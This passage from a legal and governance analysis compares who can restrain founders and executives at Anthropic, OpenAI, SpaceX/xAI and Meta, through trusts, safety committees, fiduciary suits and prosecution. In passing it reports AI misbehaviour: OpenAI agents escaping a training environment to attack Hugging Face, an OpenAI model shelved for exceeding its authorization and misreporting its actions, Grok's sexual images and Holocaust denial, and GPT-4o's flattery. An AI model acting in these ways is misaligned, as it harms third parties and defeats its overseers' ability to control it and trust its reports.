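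The agreement also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This is the clearest power to stop a release that anyone outside management has at either company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out a different process for ordinary releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee's power matters when Altman approves a release and the committee disagrees.

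Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so most of the people who would have to disagree with management also help to run the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a nonvoting observer. The agreement had given OpenAI a year to add one such director. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, notes that Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline.

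Suppose the foundation wanted to replace the commercial board for failing to discipline Altman, and needed a simple majority of its own directors. Six would have to vote for it, and at least four of those six would also sit on the commercial board. They might vote to remove themselves, but this overlap makes the foundation's formal power to remove every commercial director a weaker check.

Some directors have other reasons to keep on good terms with management. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, a software company and OpenAI business partner. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she also said of the overlapping directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

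The critics also doubt that a few part-time directors have the staff and resources to oversee OpenAI's safety work. In July 2026, news broke that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a training environment undetected and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over releases would not have prevented this, since the agents were still in training. The committee could have demanded better containment beforehand only if it had known the containment was weak.

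### What these bodies can reach

The table compares the two companies' rules as of November 2026, except for Anthropic's notice duties, which come from the certificate it had before the listing.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board, most of which the trust elects | The commercial company's board, which the foundation can replace |
| Who can stop a release? | The prospectus does not make this clear | The chief executive or a designate; the safety committee can also halt one |
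| Who above management must be told of a model change? | The trust, before a few major steps; no known duty for ordinary changes | No known duty for ordinary changes |
| Has anyone used the power? | The trust has elected directors; no known dismissal or halted release | Directors dismissed Altman in 2023, under the old structure; no known halt by the committee |

Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of major steps such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. An edit to Claude's system prompt does not resemble either of these. At OpenAI, the committee's known powers concern safety procedures and releases, and do not obviously cover a changed prompt.

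This leaves a large gap, because many of the failures in the earlier incidents began with small changes. If Anthropic's founders told staff to make Claude more agreeable, and it began encouraging users' delusions, the trustees could not order the company to undo the change. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. An engineer could publish such a change in minutes, but to get it reversed the trustees would have to learn of it, work out who was behind it, and persuade their directors to act or elect new ones.

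The trustees probably have a very low chance of finding out what they need to know (*E* in Aghion and Tirole's model) about anything smaller than a major release. Their power is therefore better suited to punishing a pattern of bad decisions than to preventing one. Executives may still behave more carefully if they think the trust's directors will eventually hear about what they did.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

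OpenAI's directors fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. At the time, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization, and its members chose their own successors. Altman had no block of shareholder votes that he could use to replace them, so he was easier to remove than the heads of SpaceX or Meta.

Altman was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and supplied it, and to "an irreplaceable labor force." Although the directors had the formal right to dismiss Altman, the people whose departure would have ruined the company had the real power to decide whether he stayed dismissed.

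An independent review later found that the board fired the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore not a clear test of whether a nonprofit board can stop a chief executive for the sake of safety. Fried and Reiter, however, write that the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it, and Stokel-Walker calls the precise dynamics contested. The review's finding deserves more weight on the directors' motives because investigators can question the people involved, though directors can also lose trust in an executive because of how he handles safety.

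On either account, the directors had decided that Altman should not run the company but could not enforce the decision. They also explained it badly, questioning his candor without naming a particular act, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. If the directors had given employees a dated list of what Altman had told the board and what was true, they might have kept more support. They might still have lost, since employees with valuable equity had a reason to want the company back to normal.

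Anthropic's design gives founders and employees a formal way to exert this kind of pressure. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, founders and employees who wanted him back could, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, overrule the trust by voting instead of threatening a mass resignation. That would be more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, but a popular founder-chief executive could again keep his job despite being dismissed by the people appointed to restrain him.

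### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on September 28 that the company had confirmed it would not do so.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions. These were serious failures because an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to supervise.

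Jain explained the decision but may not have made it, and OpenAI does not appear to have named the person or body that did. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or a designate would ordinarily have made it. The safety committee could also have halted the release or told management that it was about to, but there is no public evidence that it did either. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

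When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it took the blame as "we" and named nobody. It took the credit for shelving this model in much the same way. The decision looks right, but outsiders can't tell whether Altman made it or the committee forced it, and the difference matters. If Altman made it, the episode is evidence about his judgment, and a different chief executive might have released the model. If the committee forced it, OpenAI's new structure passed an important test.

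A safeguard can also work without anyone using it. Altman may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because he expected the committee to stop it. But when a committee never halts anything, outsiders can't tell whether management anticipates its objections or the committee doesn't dare to intervene. Minutes recording whether the committee had reviewed the model, and what it advised, would help to distinguish the two.

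### The case for insulation, and the case against

In a filing quoted by KSL, Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Insulating them from investors is meant to let them turn down profit when the mission requires it.

The trust addresses the concern that founders may also want the profit. Its members have no stake in the company, so they should find it easier than investors or employees to give up revenue for safety. Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen." Fried and Reiter are mostly critical, but they accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, since governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so fast.

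Fried and Reiter object that guardians placed above the founders answer to nobody. Investors can't replace them without a kill switch, and nobody can write a contract that pays them for benefiting humanity. The usual worry is that guardians will therefore give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors while setting back their own cause.

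The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies created a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission." The parties kept their disagreements private for about two decades, until the directors announced in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's license. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, the directors' decision led Unilever to give the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, an outcome the directors had opposed.

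Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the failed dismissal left Altman in charge and eventually drove safety-minded researchers to start rival companies. The comparison is worrying, but it rests on two cases, and the independent review casts doubt on whether OpenAI's directors were pursuing the mission. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, as the paper discloses. Even so, a trust makes a founder answerable to trustees who may not have to explain themselves to anyone, and whose mistakes can do as much harm as a founder's.

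Anthropic's kill switch makes the trustees removable so that someone can correct them. Fried and Reiter think this is why Anthropic adopted it, and they accept the drawback that trustees who fear dismissal are less likely to make an unpopular decision. No threshold for removal avoids both problems, because trustees who are easy to remove can't protect the public against the company, and nobody can correct trustees who are very hard to remove.

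The Harvard Law Review analysis raises the possibility that AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. At OpenAI, much of the pressure came from employees and a supplier. Fried and Reiter cite the analysis's description of employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders," who will care more about profit than about the social mission. Public shareholders at Anthropic have very little power, but a business partner could still withhold computing capacity, or a thousand engineers could threaten to quit.

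OpenAI's structure depends partly on people outside the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Fried as saying that if the 2025 agreement made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it. The attorneys general could refuse. Anthropic has no comparable agreement requiring a public official's consent before it weakens its trust, though it does depend on its employees.

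In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, makes the broadest attempt yet to compare these structures with what the companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published the study on the day Anthropic listed. It compares Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is an especially useful case because it has changed form twice, from a nonprofit to a company that capped investors' profits, and then to a public benefit corporation.

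Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market," favoring financial interest when it conflicts with their missions, because they constantly need to raise enormous sums to train and run their models. This suggests that legal structure does not make a large difference. If it did, the three should handle such conflicts differently, and OpenAI should have changed its conduct when it changed its form. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) says more cautiously that structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions.

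The cautious version is easier to defend, because a comparison of three companies can show that they behaved alike but not how Anthropic would have behaved without its trust. The study also leaves out xAI and Meta, where a founder has far more complete control, and a trust or foundation might look most useful when compared with those companies. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is at least hard to reconcile with the claim that financial interests always prevail. But releasing a deceptive agent two months after the Hugging Face attack could have been very expensive, so safety and financial interest may both have favored shelving it.

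Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission before profit, and to give critics new ways to apply pressure through shareholder activism and securities law. At Anthropic, activists who win over every outside shareholder will still lose an ordinary vote if the founders are united against them. The activists would have to embarrass the company, persuade the trustees, or go to court.

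## What a controlling founder owes the company

An investor who sues a founder will usually rely on *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty of people who manage a company on behalf of others. Directors and officers owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith and not enriching themselves at the company's expense. A founder who is both a director and chief executive owes these duties in both roles. A controlling shareholder also owes some duties under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and most other large American companies.

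A controlling founder owes all of these duties to the company and its shareholders. Musk owes no fiduciary duty to a woman whose photograph Grok altered, so she would need a different claim, such as one against xAI for the injury itself. Buying a share would not help her much. Shareholders can bring a *derivative suit*, which is filed in the company's name and usually against its own leaders, but the company receives any damages, as Stempel explains in *Lawsuit Accuses Zuckerberg, Meta of Failing to Address Sex Trafficking, Child Exploitation* (2023). In her case, that would be the company that built the tool. She would also have to show that the company had suffered a loss, which could be hard because a feature that humiliates thousands of people may still be profitable.

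Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, has refused to extend these duties to the wider economy. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should not pursue profits that damage the rest of the economy. The court dismissed his suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct. Corporate Board Member's *Dismissal Of Meta Shareholder Lawsuit May Spark Debate On Board's Role* warns boards that shareholders may keep filing suits about companies' role in society.

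### The duty of oversight

Directors seldom order harmful conduct themselves, but shareholders can bring a *Caremark* claim against them for failing to notice or stop it. The claim is named after a 1996 Delaware ruling about a healthcare company that had faced criminal fraud charges. According to DLA Piper (2025), the plaintiff can show either that the directors set up no system for reporting problems to them, or that they had one and failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

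Either way, the plaintiff must also show that the company suffered harm as a result and that the directors acted in bad faith. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), bad faith means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, which is why these claims often fail. Directors who were only careless rarely pay damages, because most large companies' charters excuse them from paying for breaches of the duty of care.

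The leading case on the first route is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to JD Supra, the company's board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board had done any monitoring. The court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable.

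In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that the directors had dismissed a red flag, the first crash. The court let both claims proceed, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

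By analogy, an AI company's board that never asked who could edit the live system prompt might face liability. But the standard is low. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) quotes the court in *Marchand* as saying that a board must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to set up reasonable monitoring, and that directors have great discretion in designing it. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's risk committee probably protect their boards from a claim that they failed to set up monitoring, as long as the committees meet and keep minutes, even if they never stop a bad release.

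Officers have a duty of oversight too. In January 2023, the court ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023) that shareholders could bring an oversight claim against David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. They alleged that he had ignored sexual harassment at the company and taken part in it. Duane Morris explains that an officer's duty covers matters within that officer's area of responsibility. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so a founder in that job cannot easily say that a model's safety was someone else's responsibility. A head of model behavior who ranks as an officer might also owe the duty.

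The McDonald's case also shows how little such a ruling can achieve. Five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. He then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because the board was impartial enough to decide for itself whether to sue him, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

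### The suit over Facebook's privacy failures

The most important test of these duties against a controlling founder began in April 2018, when shareholder Karen Sbriglio sued the leaders of Facebook, now Meta. She sued after Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Pension funds later joined the case, which took seven years to reach trial.

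Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* describes the main claims. The funds said that Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, had led Facebook to violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Leading a company to break the law is worse than failing to oversee it. The funds also said that the board had failed to monitor Facebook's compliance and that Zuckerberg had traded shares on inside information.

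In 2019, the company agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion. The funds also accused the directors of improperly arranging this deal to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). If that is true, the board spent shareholders' money to keep the blame away from the founder. The defendants denied all the allegations and said that Facebook had robust operations for protecting data and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

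The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and ended the next day with a settlement, before Zuckerberg, Sandberg or Reed Hastings had testified. Hastings, a former Facebook director, now sits on Anthropic's board. According to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, the shareholders had sought $8 billion from eleven people and settled for $190 million, about 2.4 percent of that. The court approved the deal in April 2026.

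Directors' and officers' insurance covered the whole settlement, so it cost Zuckerberg nothing directly. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta about $128 million. Zuckerberg, a defendant in the suit, would have an indirect share of nearly $18 million of that through his stake in Meta.

Meta also agreed to change some of its policies, though Zuckerberg kept his positions at the company and his voting power. Insurance Journal (2025) mentions tougher privacy monitoring, stronger protection for employees who report privacy failures, and a code of conduct for directors covering conflicts of interest and legal compliance. Protecting employees who speak up may be the most useful of these changes, since courts need evidence that somebody gave a warning.

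Maxwell Huffman, a lawyer for the shareholders, said the case had sent a clear message that even the most powerful directors must take oversight seriously, and it probably did worry some of them. DLA Piper thinks the prospect of testifying helped bring about the settlement, which suggests that powerful people want to avoid explaining themselves under oath even when insurers are paying. The shareholders had brought Zuckerberg before what Bovens calls a forum, in this case a court that could judge him, but they accepted money to settle, so the court never heard his explanation or ruled on his conduct.

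### Indemnity and insurance

*Indemnity* is a company's promise to cover the legal costs of its directors and officers, and sometimes what they have to pay. It makes little sense for damages that a founder owes to the company itself, because the company would be paying itself. Delaware therefore generally allows a company to cover only legal expenses in a derivative suit, but it lets the company buy insurance that pays the damages.

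SpaceX's bylaws, adopted under Texas law, make similar distinctions. The company must cover directors and officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its best interests. If a court finds someone liable to the company, SpaceX can pay only that person's expenses, and not even those if the court finds willful misconduct, disloyalty or bad faith. A finding counts only once it can no longer be appealed, and a director who settles avoids one. SpaceX may also insure people against liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify.

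Insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final ruling, which gives both sides a reason to settle. If a judge found that the defendants had acted in bad faith, the defendants could lose their coverage and the plaintiffs could lose the easiest source of money. The plaintiffs have less reason to settle when the defendant is Zuckerberg, who could afford to pay $8 billion himself.

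Few people would join an AI company's board without liability insurance, because one lawsuit could cost an ordinary director everything they own. But the same policy also protects a founder who doesn't need it.

### Proving that a founder ignored a warning

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer writes to a founder who is also chief executive, warning that a new image tool will produce sexual pictures of children. The founder launches it anyway, and regulators later fine the company.

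The shareholders must first prove that the founder received the warning, which may be difficult. They can ask to inspect the company's records before they sue, but in 2025 Delaware and Texas narrowed what they can see. Delaware now generally limits them to formal documents such as board minutes. Texas generally excludes emails, text messages and social media posts. If the engineer sent the warning in a chat message, the shareholders may never learn about it unless somebody leaks it or a prosecutor finds it.

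What the warning was about also matters. Sexual images of children are illegal, so a founder who knowingly allowed them would be in serious trouble. Flattering users or giving politically slanted answers is mostly legal, and courts treat legal but risky choices as business decisions. A suit over GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's political opinions would therefore probably fail, however clearly someone had warned the chief executive.

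The hardest part is proving what the founder was thinking. A founder may say, "I read the memo and thought the engineer was exaggerating." If that is true, the founder made a judgment, perhaps a terrible one, and courts rarely punish bad judgment. Directors can also argue that pushing the boundaries of the law is consistent with maximizing shareholder value, according to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025). In Delaware, however, directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even for profit.

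This hypothetical closely resembles New Mexico's allegation, which Meta disputes, that Zuckerberg overruled the company's safety staff. The staff had warned that AI companions could have sexual or romantic conversations with minors, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* (2026). If the allegation is true, shareholders would have unusually good evidence that a founder knew of a danger, but they would still have to prove he knew his decision was unlawful or breached his duty.

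A similar suit against Musk would be harder, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation. According to SpaceX's draft prospectus, Texas law presumes that the company's directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in obedience to the law. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A founder who never reads safety reports has probably done none of these things, so Texas law may protect a founder who stays ignorant better than one who asks questions.

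Investors who bought SpaceX shares at the June 2026 listing may bear part of the cost of Grok's worst image scandal, but they generally can't sue in the company's name over the decisions that caused it. Such suits, called derivative suits, are usually open only to people who owned shares at the time of the wrong, and the scandal came before SpaceX bought xAI.

### What Delaware's rules on controllers cover

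Delaware amended its corporate law in March 2025, after a judge there had voided Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla and while companies were leaving the state or threatening to. The state's supreme court later reversed the judge's decision.

Under the amendments, a controlling shareholder is someone who can elect or choose a majority of the directors, or who has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to match a majority owner's influence. Zuckerberg clearly qualifies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have less than a third of Alphabet's votes, so they would qualify only if they had an agreement or understanding to act together. Sam Altman does not qualify, but the OpenAI Foundation does because it appoints the commercial company's directors. Anthropic's trust also appears to qualify, so the definition appears to cover two bodies meant partly to restrain a company's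 leaders.

The amendments also protect controllers who make deals with their own companies. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve such a deal. If either group properly approves the deal, a court will not block it or award damages over it. Buying out the public shareholders requires both approvals. Controllers also no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care.

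In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, decided in February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments and let them apply to past deals. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling Stockholder* says the legislature had effectively undone years of court decisions protecting minority shareholders.

Even the stricter old rules would have done little about a harmful chatbot. They covered deals in which a controller stands on both sides, such as selling a building to the company, and let someone impartial check the price. A merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk said in October 2026 would be a "good idea," would be such a deal. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX formed a special committee to evaluate a merger, while Tesla formed its own to explore closer ties.

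Companies don't form a special committee before editing a system prompt. The edit has no price for a committee to review, and the founder receives no money from it. Shareholders could argue that Musk benefits personally when Grok's answers start to match his opinions, but they would struggle to show what that benefit is worth or how the edit harmed the company.

### Getting permission to sue

A derivative suit belongs to the company, so shareholders of a Delaware company must first ask the board to bring it, unless they can show that asking would be futile. The current test comes from a 2021 case against Zuckerberg. A court asks whether each director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a serious risk of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces that risk. If any of these is true of at least half the board, the shareholders can sue without asking.

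Directors' independence is often the main dispute. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff needed to show that one more director lacked independence, and the Delaware Supreme Court reconsidered W. J. Rankin. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Rankin had worked at Blue Bell for decades and owed his rise to its controlling family. A community fundraising campaign had also led to a building being named after him. The court found reason to doubt that Rankin could impartially decide whether to sue a member of the family.

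A founder's votes are not enough to show that directors lack independence. Martha Stewart had 94 percent of the votes at her media company, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2004 that her power to replace the directors did not by itself make them dependent on her. That ruling is probably too generous to directors, because a director who knows the founder can remove them has an obvious reason not to sue, even if the two are not friends. In a later suit over sex trafficking on Meta's platforms, shareholders again argued that many directors were beholden to Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2024). Meta replied that the shareholders should have taken their complaint to the board first.

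In Texas, shareholders must always ask the company to act before they sue on its behalf, and then usually wait 90 days. Independent directors can seek to end the case if they decide, after a reasonable inquiry, that it would not serve the company. SpaceX may ask a court to confirm at the outset that those directors are independent, and anyone who later disputes that finding needs new facts.

SpaceX shareholders also need enough stock to bring a derivative suit. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum of up to 3 percent of outstanding shares, and SpaceX requires the full 3 percent, which was worth about $53 billion at its listing price. Tully writes that probably only Musk owns enough, but Sidley points out that shareholders can combine their holdings. The public pension officials who objected to SpaceX's rules together oversee a little over $1 trillion, so they would need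 about 5 percent of it in SpaceX stock to meet the minimum.

A federal court enforced a similar threshold in March 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports that Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares and would have needed nearly 15 million to bring a derivative suit. Southwest had adopted the threshold after he complained to its board. A board can therefore make it harder to sue when it expects a lawsuit.

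In Delaware, shareholders can sue to make directors weigh a company's public benefit purpose if they own 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Many pension funds could meet this requirement at Anthropic. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2 percent. Directors who fail to weigh that purpose do not usually owe damages, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. SpaceX's charter has no public benefit purpose and allows the company to engage in any lawful activity.

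### SpaceX's arbitration clause

SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to take most disputes with the company, its directors or its controller to the Texas Business Court. A dispute goes to arbitration, a private hearing before arbitrators instead of a judge, only if another court issues a final ruling that it does not belong in the Business Court. The final rules are less sweeping than Tully reported in May, when shareholders were expected to have to arbitrate all their claims. The arbitration clause is in the bylaws, which the board can change, and not in SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*.

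Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) argues that the ban on class actions may matter more. A class action lets thousands of investors with small losses sue together, for example if a company misled them all about its chatbot's dangers. SpaceX shareholders have to sue separately, without a jury, or bring a derivative suit if they have the required 3 percent. Someone who has lost $2.50 will not hire a lawyer to sue separately. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait, and the shareholders have to share the fees unless they win.

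The arbitration would be fairly formal. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that the arbitrators must apply the Texas rules of evidence and give reasons for their decision. The arrangement's legality is also uncertain. The SEC stopped obstructing such arbitration clauses only in September 2025, and Delaware bans them for disputes about a company's internal affairs. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect shareholders to challenge SpaceX's clause.

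The bylaws could affect some of Grok's victims, because they cover disputes between shareholders and the company's leaders over anything those leaders did in their official roles. Read literally, they might apply to a woman who owns one SpaceX share and sues Musk over what Grok did to her photograph. A court might well reject that reading, since her complaint would have nothing to do with her share.

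### The case for these limits

Courts have good reasons to leave most business decisions alone. Judges know how a decision turned out, which makes the risk look more obvious than it was. They are also poorly placed to decide how often a chatbot should refuse questions about medicine, since refusing too often can also hurt people. If directors had to pay damages for every bad prompt, they might approve only timid products or tell staff to stop putting concerns in writing.

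According to The Irish Times, judges and scholars have long doubted that directors should answer for wrongdoing in operations far from the boardroom. That doubt is sensible for a part-time director who has never seen the system prompt, but less persuasive for a founder who announces on social media that one of the model's answers will be changed by morning.

Weak lawsuits are also expensive. Shareholders pay for the company's lawyers and insurance, even when the plaintiff owns only 100 shares and has almost nothing at stake, though the plaintiff's lawyer may have a lot to gain or lose. It is therefore reasonable to require some minimum holding. But a minimum set as a percentage requires a larger investment as the company's value grows, and at SpaceX it excludes almost everyone. A minimum of $2 million, like Delaware's for listed public benefit corporations, would have kept out the Southwest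 plaintiff while still letting a large pension fund sue Musk.

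## When courts and prosecutors can reach the founder personally

People can sue over their own injuries without holding 3 percent of SpaceX's shares. A woman whose photograph Grok altered can sue, for example, and the state can sue or prosecute on the public's behalf. The company is usually the easier target. To hold the founder personally responsible, a plaintiff or prosecutor has to show more than ownership.

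### Why ownership is not enough

A company is a separate legal person, so it owes its own debts and pays for wrongs its staff commit at work. Its shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares. This rule, called *limited liability*, lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, and it applies even to a shareholder with 80 percent of the votes.

The US Supreme Court applied the rule to a polluted chemical plant in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). It held that a parent company did not have to pay for the cleanup merely because it owned and controlled the subsidiary that owned the plant. The parent would be liable if it had itself managed the plant's pollution-related operations. The case concerned an environmental statute and a corporate owner, but the distinction between owning a business and running it is useful for founders too. A founder who tells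 engineers what the chatbot should stop refusing is helping to run the AI company, which goes beyond an owner's role of electing the board.

Courts can disregard a company's separate legal status and hold its owner personally liable, but they rarely do so outside cases such as an owner treating the company's bank account as their own or using the company to commit fraud. They are unlikely to do so with a listed company that has SpaceX's revenue.

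### Three routes to personal liability

People who commit a wrong are liable for it even if they were acting for a company, and American courts extend this to officers who direct or authorize the wrong. Lawyers call this *personal participation*. In the invented case, a founder who phones the manager at midnight and orders the limits taken off the chatbot has taken part in any wrong that results. Being chief executive isn't enough to make someone liable, and failing to stop a wrong usually isn't either. How much the officer must have known depends on the state and the type of claim.

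Liability for personal participation depends on who actually makes the decisions, so a founder with no title can be liable for giving an order. But a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove that he gave it, and a founder whose staff guess what he wants may never do anything a court would count as directing them.

The *responsible corporate officer* doctrine avoids that difficulty. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. They returned a few months later and found more. Park testified that he had asked about the problem and learned that the right people were dealing with it. A jury convicted him anyway, and the trial court fined him $250.

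In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he had ordered or intended it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Inspectors had also found rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970, so Park had reason to doubt that he could rely on his staff to handle the problem.

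The penalty can be heavier than Park's. After eggs from an Iowa producer caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced the owner and his son, who was chief operating officer, to three months in prison each. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

This doctrine mostly follows formal decision rights because it starts from a person's position, but someone with a senior title and no power has a defense. A chief executive who also controls the votes could hardly claim to be powerless. Prosecutors can use the doctrine only under certain statutes, mainly those on food, drugs and pollution. If a similar law had covered chatbots in May 2025, whoever was responsible for access to Grok's prompt would have been in much the same position as Park, with the February edit as the earlier warning.

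French law can also reach a *de facto manager*, someone who independently carries out acts of management without holding the office. Britain has a related category, the shadow director, whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to following. Both categories depend on who actually makes the decisions, and a court can infer this from a pattern, such as repeated complaints that staff always act on, even if no single message looks like an order. The British definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires that the directors follow the person's instructions, so it may not cover a founder who deals directly with the engineers.

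France's penal code makes people criminally liable only for their own conduct, so prosecutors cannot convict someone merely for being a de facto manager. They must show that the manager committed an offence or knowingly helped someone else commit one. For some regulatory breaches, however, French courts hold the head of a business responsible for what subordinates did. The head can avoid liability by having delegated the matter, but only if the delegate had the competence, authority and means to deal with it. An engineer who cannot refuse the founder would not meet that standard.

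### The French investigation of Musk and Yaccarino

The most serious attempt to hold an AI founder personally responsible for a model's output began on January 12, 2025, when Paris prosecutors received two reports about the algorithm of the social network X. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) says one came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, who complained of Musk's "personal interventions" in running the platform. The other came from a cybersecurity official. That July, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) announced a police inquiry into individuals as well as the company.

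Investigators later expanded the investigation to include Grok's sexual images and its posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. In one widely shared reply, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. It later wrote that this was wrong.

On February 3, 2026, police searched X's Paris offices. The same day, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, as de facto and de jure managers of X at the time of the events. Going by the order of the names, Musk was evidently the de facto manager and Yaccarino the de jure one. Prosecutors summoned other X employees only as witnesses.

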